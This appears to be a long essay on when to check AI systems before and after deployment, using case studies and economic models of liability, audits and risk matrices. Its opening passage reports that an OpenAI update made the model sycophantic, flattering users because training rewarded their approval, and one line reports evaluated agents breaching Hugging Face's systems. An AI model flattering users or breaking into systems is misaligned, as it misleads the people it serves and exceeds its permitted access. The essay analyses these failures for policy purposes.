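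In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping it in check. During training, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed the model's memory and the freshness of its data. Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself.

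OpenAI judged the trial with users partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on ratings of the same kind. People sometimes rate agreement highly, so a sycophantic model could do well in both training and the trial for the same reason. A larger sample would not have fixed this flaw. Butler and Finelli warned that programs can share mistakes, and a test can likewise share the mistakes of the training it is meant to check.

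OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. Users complained in public while staff watched early usage, and by Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It could do this because the model ran on servers it controlled and the old version was still available. This is close to what Collingridge meant by a decision that is easy to correct. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the update harmed in those few days.

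OpenAI already knew that sycophancy was a risk. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, the company had instructed them not to be sycophantic, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers at the company were studying related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. It would have been hard to predict that this combination of changes would produce sycophancy, but much easier to test the finished model for it. OpenAI has since added such tests.

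The severity of the harm was less predictable. OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. A flattering answer matters much more when someone is deciding whether to stop taking a medicine than when they want a birthday poem.

OpenAI says it should have paid more attention to the employees' doubts, and it now lets such judgements block a launch. This seems sensible, though hindsight makes the doubts look more decisive than they were. OpenAI did not report how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless. If that happens with half of all updates, following the rule will hold up many harmless launches.

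### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a model to help find fraud in applications for childcare benefit. It scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and applicants without it received higher risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that officials suspended the benefits of people the model selected and investigated them. A missing signature could lead to a demand to repay a large sum at once. The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of fraud, and some lost their homes, their jobs or their marriages.

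Nobody assessed the risks to human rights before the model went into use, according to Amnesty International. When parents asked what was wrong with their applications, they often got no answer. The officials who handled the cases could not see what information had produced a score. Journalists, politicians and supervisory bodies could not obtain meaningful information about the model either.

Citizens, lawyers, whistle-blowers and the National Ombudsman warned about the treatment of parents, but the authorities failed to act. The affair reached the wider public in 2018, five years after the model's introduction. In May 2019, the news organisations RTL Nieuws and Trouw reported that the data protection authority was looking into the use of nationality in fraud investigations, according to Dutch News' *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (2019). The authority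 reported in July 2020 that the processing of second nationalities was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office should have deleted these data in 2014, but in May 2018 it still held them for over 1.4 million people, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). The government fell over the affair in 2021.

The discrimination was foreseeable. Somebody had chosen nationality as an input, and anyone who read the list of inputs and knew discrimination law could have objected on the first day. The model could change its own workings as it learned from new cases, which is a reason to doubt any detailed forecast of its scores, but nobody needed such a forecast to see the problem.

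Much of the suffering came from the harsh repayment rules, and Amnesty International does not claim that the model caused all of it. An analyst who studied only the model's error rate might have concluded that a wrong score meant an extra check and a few weeks' delay. To see how bad an error could be, the analyst would also have had to follow a case through the suspension, the demand for repayment and the appeal.

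Methods for this exist. *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare* (Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, 2025) treats such harms as products of a whole system of laws, agencies, staff and software. It applies a safety engineering technique to Dutch social security, mapping the system's controls and looking for the ways each can prove inadequate. The technique has mostly been used in fields such as aviation, where people agree on what counts as safe. In welfare they often don't, so Segeren and colleagues first studied the interests and views of the organisations involved. It remains uncertain whether an analyst in 2013 would have predicted evictions, although the rules that led to them were already available.

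A better method might not have helped, because the tax authorities had a reason not to look for harm. They had to show that fraud detection paid for itself by recovering enough money from the people they accused. Under this pressure, they could easily have played down the harm in an analysis they wrote themselves. A related case suggests that a legal duty to carry out an assessment isn't enough either. In 2022 the data protection authority ruled on a separate fraud blacklist. According to the summary in the EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, one of the breaches it found concerned the data protection officer's advice on the impact assessment.

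Such practices continued after the scandal. The data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). In 2025 it questioned whether many of the tax office's algorithms were lawful. Bits of Freedom, the campaign group that reported this in *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025), criticised the algorithms more harshly.

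### What nobody could have known

An ordinary check before launch could have found the fault in each of the three cases, so none is a good example of an unknowable risk. Such failures are much better evidence that organisations leave out checks they could have made, and writers misuse them when they cite them to prove that risk analysis must be incomplete. A stricter duty to test before deployment might have prevented all three failures.

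The medicines provide better support for the claim. A side effect that affects one patient in 5,000 will usually not appear in a trial of 1,000 people, however honest and competent the researchers are. Some facts also cannot be learned before deployment because the world changes afterwards. Researchers testing a sepsis model in 2018 could not have tried it on patients with COVID-19, and OpenAI could not have measured in 2024 how people would confide in ChatGPT a year later. O'Brien and colleagues add that a series of small updates to a released model could be dangerous if developers do not assess each one.

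An authority can catch more of the detectable risks before launch by asking for an outside check, a test on local data or a list of inputs. For risks that don't yet exist or are too rare to measure, it has to rely on monitoring and on the power to act after launch. That power is also useful for detectable risks, since some organisations will skip the checks whatever the law requires.

AI systems can also cause harm before launch. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was still evaluating breached Hugging Face's systems.

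### Failures that enter the record and those that don't

The three cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show how often analysis before deployment fails. If a bank finds in testing that its model treats missing incomes as zero and fixes the error, newspapers have no harm to report.

Other gaps in the record make AI look safer than it is. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) note in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that civil society groups compile the main public databases of AI incidents from public channels. The AI Incident Database, for example, documents the Dutch affair with a press article. These databases are therefore unlikely to include a harm that no journalist or researcher has noticed.

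Some faults are also much easier to notice than others. Millions of people could see the sycophantic answers and post them online, and the problem was plain within days. Each Dutch parent saw only their own family's letters and could not compare scores with anyone else's. A patient whose sepsis the model missed would not know that it should have raised an alert. A database built from public complaints will therefore contain many more of the easily noticed faults, even if the others do more damage.

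Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database for safety reports on 903 medical devices and looked for notices from regulators in 18 European countries. They found nothing for 826 of the devices, yet 22 of those 826 were recalled, about half of all the recalled devices. The search may have missed some reports filed under other names, but even in this closely regulated field, an absence of reports is poor evidence that a device has no serious fault.

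To calculate an incident rate, an analyst also needs to know how many systems are in use and how much people use them. Fifty recorded failures would mean that at most 5% of systems had failed if there were 1,000 in use, but at most 0.005% if there were a million. For AI devices, the FDA's list at least gives the number of products. For most other AI, Stein and colleagues find that governments and the public know very little about which sectors use which systems, or how heavily.

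One proposal is for governments to ask companies for figures such as the number of users, the volume of requests from each sector and the purposes of those requests. Users' privacy and commercial secrecy limit what companies can share. Voluntary requests are flexible but may bring answers mainly from companies on good terms with the government, so the data would have their own selection bias. Some laws now impose a duty to report serious incidents, which makes it harder to leave out the bad cases. But even an authority that hears of every incident can't calculate how common they are until it knows how many systems are running.

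## Economic models of when to make and check rules

Effort before a launch and effort afterwards both have costs, so incident records alone can't settle how much of each is needed. Economists have compared those costs in simple models since the 1980s. The conclusions depend heavily on the assumptions, but a reader can change an assumption and see whether the conclusions change.

### Lawsuits or safety rules

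The older models compare regulation with liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused. Under strict liability, a bank pays for the harm its credit model causes, even if the bank was careful. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if a court finds that it took too little care. Either way, the prospect of paying gives the bank a reason to prevent harm. Regulation instead sets rules for the bank to follow before anyone is hurt.

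Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Faure, Visscher and Weber explain each condition in *Liability for Unknown Risks*.

The choice depends partly on who knows more about the risk. A bank that understands its model better than any official can use that knowledge to avoid liability, whereas badly informed officials may require the wrong tests. But an authority that has seen the same fault at ten banks may know more about it than an eleventh bank does.

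It also matters whether the company could pay for the harm it causes. A start-up with one million euros that might cause ten million euros of harm can lose only a tenth of what its victims would lose, so it has too little reason to be careful. A test that it must pass before launch avoids this problem.

Liability also fails if nobody sues, which can happen when the harm appears years later, is hard to trace to one company, or is spread thinly over many people. If a faulty model overcharges 100,000 borrowers by 20 euros each, the total is two million euros. But hardly anyone will go to court over 20 euros, which economists call rational apathy.

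The last condition is administrative cost. A court spends nothing on a case until someone brings one, but a regulator pays its inspectors even when nothing goes wrong. Letting people sue a neighbour who fells a tree carelessly therefore costs less than requiring a permit for every felling.

Societies mostly leave ordinary accidents to liability and regulate activities that seriously endanger health or the environment. Shavell concluded that this practice is broadly sensible.

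For a credit model, the conditions conflict. A large bank probably knows its model best and can pay for most mistakes, which favours liability. But refused applicants rarely know that they have a claim, which favours regulation. For the most capable general-purpose models, the company's ability to pay seems the most important condition. No company could pay for a catastrophe, so liability gives the weakest protection against the worst harms. This is a good argument for checks before deployment, even incomplete ones.

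### Reasons to use both

Many laws combine the two approaches. American drug makers must test a new medicine before they sell it, and patients can still sue them afterwards.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell explained why a law might combine safety standards with liability. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company is, so a single standard will be too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability alone also falls short, because some companies escape lawsuits or can't pay the damages. Under a combined law, the standard sets a minimum for everyone, and the threat of a lawsuit pushes the more dangerous companies to do more.

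Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, gave a different reason, which holds even if every victim sues and every company can pay. Under a negligence rule, a company may not know how much care a court will demand. In their 1987 working paper, they write the company's expected cost as

C(x) + A(x) × R(x)

where *x* is the amount of care, C(x) is what the care costs, A(x) is the expected harm, and R(x) is the probability that a court will find the care insufficient. Society would do best with the level of care that minimises C(x) + A(x).

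The uncertainty has two opposite effects. If the company expects to pay for only half of the harm, it gains only half of the benefit of reducing that harm, so it may take too little care. But a little more care also lowers its chance of losing in court, which may lead it to take too much.

A bank's choice between basic, thorough and exhaustive testing shows both effects. The figures are invented, and amounts are in thousands of euros. If the standard is clear, the court requires thorough testing. If it is slightly unclear, the bank's chance of losing in court is 100% with basic testing, 30% with thorough testing and zero with exhaustive testing. If it is very unclear, the chances are 50%, 45% and 40%.

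| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Cost to society | Bank's cost, clear standard | Bank's cost, slightly unclear | Bank's cost, very unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 60 |
| Thorough | 40 | 50 | 90 | 40 | 55 | 62.5 |
| Exhaustive | 50 | 45 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 68 |

Thorough testing is best for society, and the bank chooses it when the standard is clear. When the standard is slightly unclear, the bank pays for exhaustive testing to be safe in court. When the standard is very unclear, more testing barely improves the bank's chances in court, so it does the minimum. A regulation requiring at least thorough testing would prevent too little testing under a very unclear standard, but not too much testing under a slightly unclear one.

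Kolstad and colleagues use car accidents as an example where the legal standard is clear, and genetic engineering, then a new technology, as one where it is unclear. AI is probably closer to genetic engineering, since few courts have decided how much testing is enough. They also find that a regulator should set a lower standard when liability also applies than when regulation applies alone. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) later completed part of the argument by adding a mild assumption.

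Schwartzstein and Shleifer add that safety standards can protect useful innovation. If a new product benefits society more than it benefits its maker, fear of lawsuits may keep it off the market. They suggest that meeting a standard should sometimes reduce a company's penalties or protect it from liability altogether. But a fully protected company has little reason to look for risks that the standard omits.

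Faure and colleagues report a dispute over whether liability for risks that nobody has discovered yet can make companies more careful. Some economists think it can't, because nobody can take precautions against an unknown danger. But it can encourage companies to do research, and they are often the first to see signs of trouble. A negligence rule encourages research less if courts consider only what was known when the company acted, because a company can then avoid liability by not investigating. Making companies liable for all the harm they cause may instead lead them to abandon useful products. Faure and colleagues conclude that the best rule depends on the type of case.

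### Who fills the gaps in a law

Like risk analysts, legislators can't foresee every case. Pistor and Xu (2003), in *Incomplete law*, call a law complete if it states unambiguously everything it covers, so that a court only has to establish the facts. They argue that no general law can be complete, because it must apply to many people for a long time while the world changes.

In the late nineteenth century, some German households connected themselves to power lines without paying. The criminal code defined theft as taking someone's asset, so the supreme court acquitted the accused because it decided that electricity was not an asset. In 1900 the legislature made taking electricity a separate offence. Broader wording can avoid such gaps. For example, a general duty not to harm others through negligence covers both electricity and credit models, but nobody knows exactly what it requires until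 a court decides.

Someone therefore needs the power to interpret the law, adapt it and extend it to new cases, which Pistor and Xu call residual lawmaking power. A legislature can keep this power, or leave it to courts or a regulator. Legislatures often take years to change a statute. Courts can adapt the law sooner, but to stay impartial they must wait for someone to bring a case, usually after the harm has occurred. A regulator can watch a market, investigate, change its rules and stop an activity without waiting for a complaint. Pistor and Xu compare the regulator to a police officer who stops a driver for swerving, tests them for alcohol and keeps them off the road, although only a court can convict them.

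They don't conclude that regulators should always have this power. Regulators cost money, and they may forbid useful activities or miss harmful ones. Giving them the power makes sense when three conditions hold:

- Change is too fast for legislators and courts to keep up.
- The harm could spread to many people, and a court could not put it right afterwards.
- Harmful actions are similar enough for officials to describe and monitor them at a reasonable cost.

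The duties of company directors don't meet these conditions. Business decisions vary too much for standard rules, and a bad one mostly harms the company's own shareholders, so legislators have largely left the matter to courts. In the sale of shares, by contrast, swindlers kept inventing new methods of fraud, and repeated scandals damaged confidence in the whole market. English courts and legislators tried to adapt but fell behind. Stock exchanges, and later state agencies, began to supervise the market.

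In *Law enforcement under incomplete law* (2002), Pistor and Xu call this weakness of the courts "deterrence failure", meaning the cost to society when the threat of a court case doesn't prevent harmful acts.

Credit models meet the conditions fairly well. Officials can run the same tests at many banks, and one provider's fault could affect thousands of applicants. The difficult case is a potentially very serious harm that nobody can yet describe well enough to write a rule against. Pistor and Xu think the law is least effective here. They suggest giving a regulator discretion to extend its control once there is enough evidence. The US Securities Act of 1933, for example, lets the Securities and Exchange Commission make, amend and cancel rules as needed.

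This argument comes closest, of those in these models, to supporting the claim that lawmakers should decide supervisors' powers in advance. But Pistor and Xu assume that legislators, courts and regulators all serve the public, and leave aside corruption and capture, where a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Both dangers are reasons to limit broad powers. Pistor and Xu also acknowledge that letting one agency both make and enforce rules is in tension with the separation of powers. Their evidence, from the history of financial markets in England, the United States and Germany, helps explain why regulators emerged there but can't show which powers would work for AI.

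### When a rule applies and when someone checks it

A regulator also has to decide when to use its powers. Gillis and colleagues distinguish the stage of a system's life that a rule governs (rule timing) from the stage at which someone checks compliance (scrutiny timing).

A ban on using nationality as an input applies to the stage before training. An authority can check compliance when it licenses the lender, during a conformity assessment before launch, or only after approval rates turn out to differ between groups. A requirement that a trained model pass a stress test applies to the stage between training and launch, and the authority can check compliance then or later. A limit on the gap in approval rates applies to outcomes, so the authority can check compliance only once the model is in use.

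An authority can make a rule early and postpone an expensive inspection until there is a warning sign. American discrimination law already works this way. If an employer's screening tool selects men at a higher rate than women, a court may ask whether the employer had a business justification for the tool, and so examine a choice the employer made before using it.

### A lender and its regulator

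Gillis and colleagues compare several of these arrangements in a numerical example. A lender chooses among three credit models: a risky one that approves many borrowers, a conservative one that approves only very safe borrowers, and an imprecise one that makes needless errors. After launch, the economy is either strong or weak. The regulator wants wide access to credit in a strong economy, but in a weak one it worries about borrowers who can't repay.

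The table gives the lender's profit, the outcome the regulator can observe, and the regulator's utility, which measures how much the regulator values each result.

| Credit model | Lender's profit, strong economy | Lender's profit, weak economy | Regulator's utility, strong economy | Regulator's utility, weak economy | Outcome, strong economy | Outcome, weak economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
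| Risky | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 | Great | Bad |
| Conservative | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Good | Good |
| Imprecise | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Bad | Bad |

Before choosing, the lender gets a signal from its training data. The signal is optimistic three times in four, and the economy then has a two-thirds chance of being strong. Otherwise the signal is pessimistic, and the economy is certain to be weak. Overall, the economy is strong half the time.

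After an optimistic signal, the lender and the regulator both prefer the risky model. It gives the regulator an expected utility of (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × −1) = 3, compared with 2 for the conservative model. After a pessimistic signal, the lender still earns more with the risky model (2 against 1), but the regulator prefers the conservative one (2 against −1). An ideal rule would therefore allow the risky model after an optimistic signal and prevent it after a pessimistic one.

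With no rule, the lender always uses the risky model. The regulator's expected utility is (1/2 × 5) + (1/2 × −1) = 2. If the regulator bans the risky model, the lender uses the conservative one and the regulator again gets 2. The ban prevents bad loans in a weak economy but also good ones in a strong economy.

The regulator could instead punish the lender for any bad outcome, with a penalty that reduces its profit to −6. Even after an optimistic signal, the risky model would then earn the lender only (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × −6) = 2 on average, compared with 3 for the conservative model. The lender would always choose the conservative model, and the regulator would again get 2. The harsh penalty has the same effect as a ban because it applies even when the lender chose well and was unlucky.

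With an audit before launch, the regulator pays a cost *c* to examine the lender's model and data, and allows the risky model only after an optimistic signal. Its expected utility is

(1/2 × 5) + (1/4 × −1) + (1/4 × 2) − c = 2.75 − c

The first term covers a strong economy, which occurs only after an optimistic signal. The second covers an optimistic signal followed by a weak economy, and the third covers a pessimistic signal. The audit is better than a ban or no rule if 2.75 − *c* is greater than 2, so *c* must be below 0.75.

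The regulator can also wait for a bad outcome before it audits. It then imposes the harsh penalty if the lender used the risky model despite a pessimistic signal, and does nothing if the signal was optimistic. The lender has no reason to ignore a pessimistic signal or to fear an honest mistake, so it makes the choices the regulator wants. A bad outcome now occurs only when the economy is weak after an optimistic signal, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected cost of auditing is therefore *c*/4, and the regulator's utility is 2.75 − *c*/4. This exceeds 2 whenever *c* is below 3, so the regulator can afford an audit four times as expensive.

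| Arrangement | Model after an optimistic signal | Model after a pessimistic signal | Regulator's expected utility | Lender's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Risky | Risky | 2 | 4 |
| Ban on the risky model | Conservative | Conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Harsh penalty for bad outcomes | Conservative | Conservative | 2 | 2.5 |
| Audit before launch | Risky | Conservative | 2.75 − c | 3.75 |
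| Audit after a bad outcome | Risky | Conservative | 2.75 − c/4 | 3.75 |
| Lighter penalty for bad outcomes | Risky | Conservative | 2.75 | 3.25 |

The last row shows that the regulator may not need an audit. Suppose the penalty for a bad outcome reduces the lender's profit to 0 instead of −6. After an optimistic signal, the risky model earns the lender 4 on average, more than the conservative model's 3. After a pessimistic signal, it earns 0, less than the conservative model's 1. The lender makes the right choice both times, and the regulator gets 2.75 without paying for an audit. The example treats observing outcomes as free. Any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 after a bad outcome would work.

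So the example doesn't prove that a regulator must look inside the lender's model. But to choose a penalty in the right range, the regulator has to know the lender's profits and the probabilities. The lender must also be able to pay. Suppose the economy had a 40% chance of being strong even after a pessimistic signal. The regulator would still prefer the conservative model, but a penalty that left the lender with 0 would no longer deter it from using the risky model, which would earn it 2.4 on average, compared with 2.2 for the conservative one. A heavier penalty would work only if the lender had enough money to pay it, which is one of Shavell's conditions.

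### When threats fail or the harm is worse

If the threat of an audit after a bad outcome works, every audit finds that the lender obeyed the rule. A regulator with a small budget may then decide that audits waste money, and once lenders notice, the threat stops working. Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the regulator will stick to its policy. A real authority might need a legal duty to investigate certain outcomes.

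The case for waiting depends on the threat deterring lenders, but some may ignore it, perhaps because they expect to be bankrupt before the audit. If half of them used the risky model after a pessimistic signal, the regulator's utility from waiting would fall to 2.375 − 3*c*/8. The audit before launch would still give 2.75 − *c*, because it keeps the wrong model out of use, so it would be the better choice whenever *c* was below 0.6.

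An audit also has to reveal the differences between models that matter to the regulator. A complex model may be too difficult to examine in full, so the regulator may have to rely on a simplified description. Gillis and colleagues point out that a description of general behaviour might group the risky and conservative models together, apart from the imprecise one, which would be useless to a regulator who needs to tell the risky model from the conservative one. They suggest describing how the model uses a few important variables, or testing it on chosen cases.

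The best choice changes if the harm is more serious. If the regulator's utility from the risky model in a weak economy were −3 instead of −1, having no rule would give it only 1, while a ban would still give it 2. An audit before launch would give it 2.25 − c, so the audit would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 0.25. For an audit after a bad outcome, the cost limit would fall from 3 to 1.

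Below −4, the regulator would prefer the conservative model even after an optimistic signal. A ban would then be the best policy, since no audit result would justify letting the lender use the risky model. Gillis and colleagues likewise find that early restrictions are more attractive when the company's interests differ greatly from the public's, or when the regulator has little idea what training will produce. They note that fears of AI as a threat to human existence often involve both conditions.

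The case for relying on penalties and compensation is also weaker when money can't repair the harm. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds that negligence liability alone is inefficient for deaths and serious injuries, where victims receive only partial compensation, and that the best policy may combine liability with safety rules.

The answer also depends on probabilities that the regulator may not know. In the original example, the risky model is worth allowing after an optimistic signal only if the chance of a strong economy is above 50%. If a weak economy led to a loss of 10, that threshold would rise to 80%. An audit can show what the lender's data suggested, but it can't settle a dispute between experts who put the chance at 40% and 90%. A cautious regulator might then choose the conservative model because its worst case is the least bad. That would protect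 borrowers, but the lender would refuse many people who would have repaid.

A more basic limitation is that the example leaves out unforeseen risks. It contains three known models and two known states of the economy, so the regulator always knows what could go wrong. The example can show when a warning sign should prompt an inspection, but not how to notice a harm that nobody was watching for.

A richer simulation might help, but there is little evidence so far. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues simulated a market in which AI companies compete and a regulator reacts to public test scores, incidents and news. In one run, a critical incident reduced the leading company's market share by 36 percentage points within a month, and the regulator ordered an audit five months later. This illustrates how a regulator that waits for incidents may act late, but it is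 one run of a simulation that the researchers use to generate hypotheses. They didn't compare early audits with late ones. They propose a study of whether audits make companies keep their safety promises, and the simulation could also be used to vary the timing of audits.

### Keeping options open

When a launch could cause irreversible harm, waiting for more information can be worthwhile even if the launch looks beneficial on average. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to decide later.

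Suppose a new system has a 70% chance of bringing a benefit of 10 million euros and a 30% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 15 million. Launching now is worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 15) = 2.5 million on average. If a year of testing would cost one million and reveal whether the system is safe, waiting is worth (0.7 × 10) − 1 = 6 million on average, because the company would launch only a safe system. A company that compared only the expected benefits and losses of launching now would launch immediately, even though testing first is worth more.

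The answer changes if someone can withdraw the system quickly. If withdrawal limited the loss to 2 million, an immediate launch would be worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 2) = 6.4 million, slightly more than waiting. Waiting is also a poor choice if the company learns nothing from the tests, because it would face the same gamble a year later, having spent another million. This may well happen with harms that depend on how people respond once a system is in use. A limited release may be better than either a full launch or a long delay if the harm stays within the trial.

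The same reasoning applies to the lender example, where the regulator can forbid a model before launch or punish the lender afterwards, but can't change a model in use. Neither kind of audit prevents the loss when an optimistic signal turns out to be wrong. Suppose the utility is −10 if the lender keeps using the risky model throughout a weak economy, but −1 if the regulator can order a switch to the conservative model at the first signs of trouble. Without that power, the regulator should ban the risky model and accept a utility of 2. If it can order the switch, it can allow the model after an optimistic signal and expect 2.75, minus the cost of audits and monitoring.

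The order would have to come in time to keep the loss above −4. Monthly figures might be enough for loan losses that grow slowly. An order would probably come too late for a harm that is complete within minutes, so the regulator would still need the ban.

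## Proposals for matching tools to systems

An authority can order a lender to switch models at the first signs of trouble only if it already has that power and can see the lender's figures. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which tools should cover which systems before anyone knows what will go wrong. Giving the authority every tool for every system would be expensive, and unnecessary for most systems. Several proposals, mostly from Germany, sort systems by features observable before launch.

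### Potential harm and the scope for agency loss

Krafft and colleagues give the most detailed proposal. They start from agency theory, which studies what happens when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) to act in their interest, as shareholders rely on a manager. In their version, the principal is the person a decision affects, and the agent is the system together with the people who commission, design and run it. Agency loss is the gap between what the system does and what the people affected can legitimately expect of it. A job applicant can't expect to get the job, for example, but can expect the system not to mark women down.

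One axis of Krafft and colleagues' matrix is potential harm, which depends on what the system decides, how many people it affects, and whether small effects add up to damage that no individual would notice. Every system makes some wrong decisions, as people do, so they count only harm that results from agency loss, such as harm from errors that a better design would have avoided.

The other axis is the scope for agency loss, meaning how much room the system has to depart from people's legitimate expectations. Four questions help to estimate it:

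- Can people easily switch to another service? They usually can't if the state runs the system.
- Can they judge the results for themselves?
- Is the system complex enough to learn rules that nobody intended?
- Does it act without a person checking its decisions?

Most risk matrices have probability on this axis, but Krafft and colleagues use scope because people often don't know the probabilities. An analyst can answer the four questions by looking at the market and the system's design, even if it has no track record. Analysts who need a probability may leave out dangers they can't quantify, as American nuclear regulators did with terrorism. Krafft and colleagues instead treat uncertainty about a system as a possible source of agency loss, and therefore as a reason to supervise it more closely.

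The disadvantage is that a wide scope for agency loss doesn't mean that any will occur. A company may have every opportunity to favour itself, never do so, and still face strict supervision. This seems acceptable when the tool imposes little burden, such as a duty to disclose basic information, but it is a serious drawback when the tool is a ban.

### Five classes of supervision

Krafft and colleagues divide the matrix into five classes.

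| Class | Potential harm | Scope for agency loss | Tools | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible | Very small | No special rules, or hardly any | A service that picks clothes for customers, who can send them back |
| 1 | Negligible for each decision, but it adds up | Some | Disclosure of basic information, black-box tests | A search engine's placement of advertisements |
| 2 | Significant | Notable | Checks of what the system aims at and how well it decides | A system that selects job applicants |
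| 3 | Severe | Notable | Comprehensive audits, traceable decisions | Detection of breast cancer in scans |
| 4 | Intolerable | Considerable | A ban | Lethal autonomous weapons, though this is disputed |

In class 0, customers know whether they like the clothes, and a company that chooses badly will lose them to a competitor. Search engine users are in a weaker position, because they can't tell what an unbiased engine would have shown them. If the company slightly favours its own products, no single search reveals the bias, but it distorts competition over millions of searches. A black-box test with thousands of queries can reveal the pattern.

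For hiring systems, Krafft and colleagues want examiners to go further and establish what the system was built to achieve. An examiner can inspect a model and its training data and calculate whether the model meets a chosen standard of fairness, whereas nobody can inspect a human recruiter's motives. Krafft and colleagues put social networks that filter news for millions of people in the same class as hiring systems, because these networks could damage public debate.

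A mistake in detecting breast cancer can mean an untreated tumour or the needless removal of a breast. Class 3 auditors would therefore examine where the training data came from, how the developers measured quality, and whether someone can reconstruct an individual decision afterwards. The law might also allow only models that people can interpret. Even a thorough audit can't settle how much worse one type of error is than another, and Krafft and colleagues note there may be good reasons to involve the people affected in deciding this.

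They don't draw sharp lines between the classes, and they say regulators must still assess individual cases. But the matrix lets lawmakers choose tools without a list of faults. An authority with the right to send test queries to a search engine could check this year for bias towards the company's own products, and next year for a problem nobody has thought of yet.

The tools the proposal assigns to classes 1 to 3 are almost all ways of obtaining information or testing the system. Krafft and colleagues accept that transparency is of little use without sanctions, but they don't say which sanctions or orders belong to which class. An authority with only the class 2 tools could discover that a hiring system discriminates but have no power to suspend it. Lawmakers would have to add powers to intervene and punish.

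### Other ways of sorting systems

In an earlier report for the German consumer federation vzbv (2019), Krafft and Zweig used a different second axis, which was how easily someone could get another assessment after a wrong decision. One of their examples was car insurance that sets the premium by monitoring how the customer drives. Drivers could still choose an ordinary policy, which limited the harm. Krafft and Zweig still wanted insurers to provide a permanent interface for testing whether the system discriminated, because they thought checks after the event would not be enough. They wrote that if ordinary policies disappeared, regulators would have to reassess the same software and might need to ban it.

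In October 2019, the German government's Data Ethics Commission proposed a single scale that combined the severity and likelihood of harm into five levels of "criticality". Systems at level 1 would need no special measures. At level 2, operators might have to publish a risk assessment and disclose information to supervisors. Systems at level 3 might also need a licence before use, and those at level 4 a live interface through which supervisors could monitor them continuously. Systems at level 5 would face a partial or complete ban. The commission also wanted operators to log each run of sensitive software that might cause lasting harm, and to appoint a contact person with a duty to cooperate with the authorities.

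Unlike Krafft and colleagues, the commission uses likelihood, but the difference may be small in practice. Although a new system has no record from which to estimate likelihood, the commission suggests judging it partly by the system's role in the decision, the complexity of the decision and whether its effects are reversible. An official can assess all three without a numerical probability.

Researchers in Berlin and Bremen objected that AI systems are too varied for a single scale. In the Weizenbaum Institute's *An AI test for Europe* (2021), they proposed a matrix that separates system-related risks, such as bias and opacity, from application-related risks, which come from how a system is used. Their example of high risk on both axes is COMPAS, software that American judges use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It too often wrongly rated people of colour as high risk. Other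 researchers reduced this distortion by using fewer than COMPAS's 137 parameters, and the Weizenbaum Institute researchers think this could in theory move the software from the matrix's red zone to its yellow zone. The matrix is useful because it separates what a provider can repair from what depends on how the deployer chooses to use the system.

*Die Regulierung Künstlicher Intelligenz* (Müller, Schüßler and Kirchner, 2020) lists possible tools for this matrix, including compulsory insurance, a register of systems, and live interfaces that raise an alarm when a system reaches a critical limit. The list doesn't specify which tools belong in which part of the matrix, so it gives lawmakers less guidance than the classes of Krafft and colleagues do.

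The researchers give a dating app as an example of a harmless application and write that its users need not fear physical or financial damage. But fraudsters and stalkers also use dating apps, and the algorithm helps determine whom they meet. The app may still belong in the low-risk zone, but the example shows how easily someone can put a system in the wrong zone by overlooking a harm.

### Does a matrix still need the missing analysis?

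Critics can therefore object that lawmakers who use a matrix still have to analyse risk. They must judge how much harm a system could do before they can put it in a class, and the matrix may make a rough guess look more rigorous than it is.

A mathematical analysis by Cox (2008), *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

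Suppose a bank calls a fault likely if its probability is above 50%, and serious if it would cost more than 500,000 euros. It rates a fault as high risk if both are true, medium if one is true and low if neither is. A fault with a 60% chance of costing 150,000 euros gets a medium rating, and one with a 40% chance of costing 350,000 euros gets a low rating. But the expected losses are 90,000 and 140,000 euros respectively, so if the bank followed its ratings, it would repair the fault with the smaller expected loss first.

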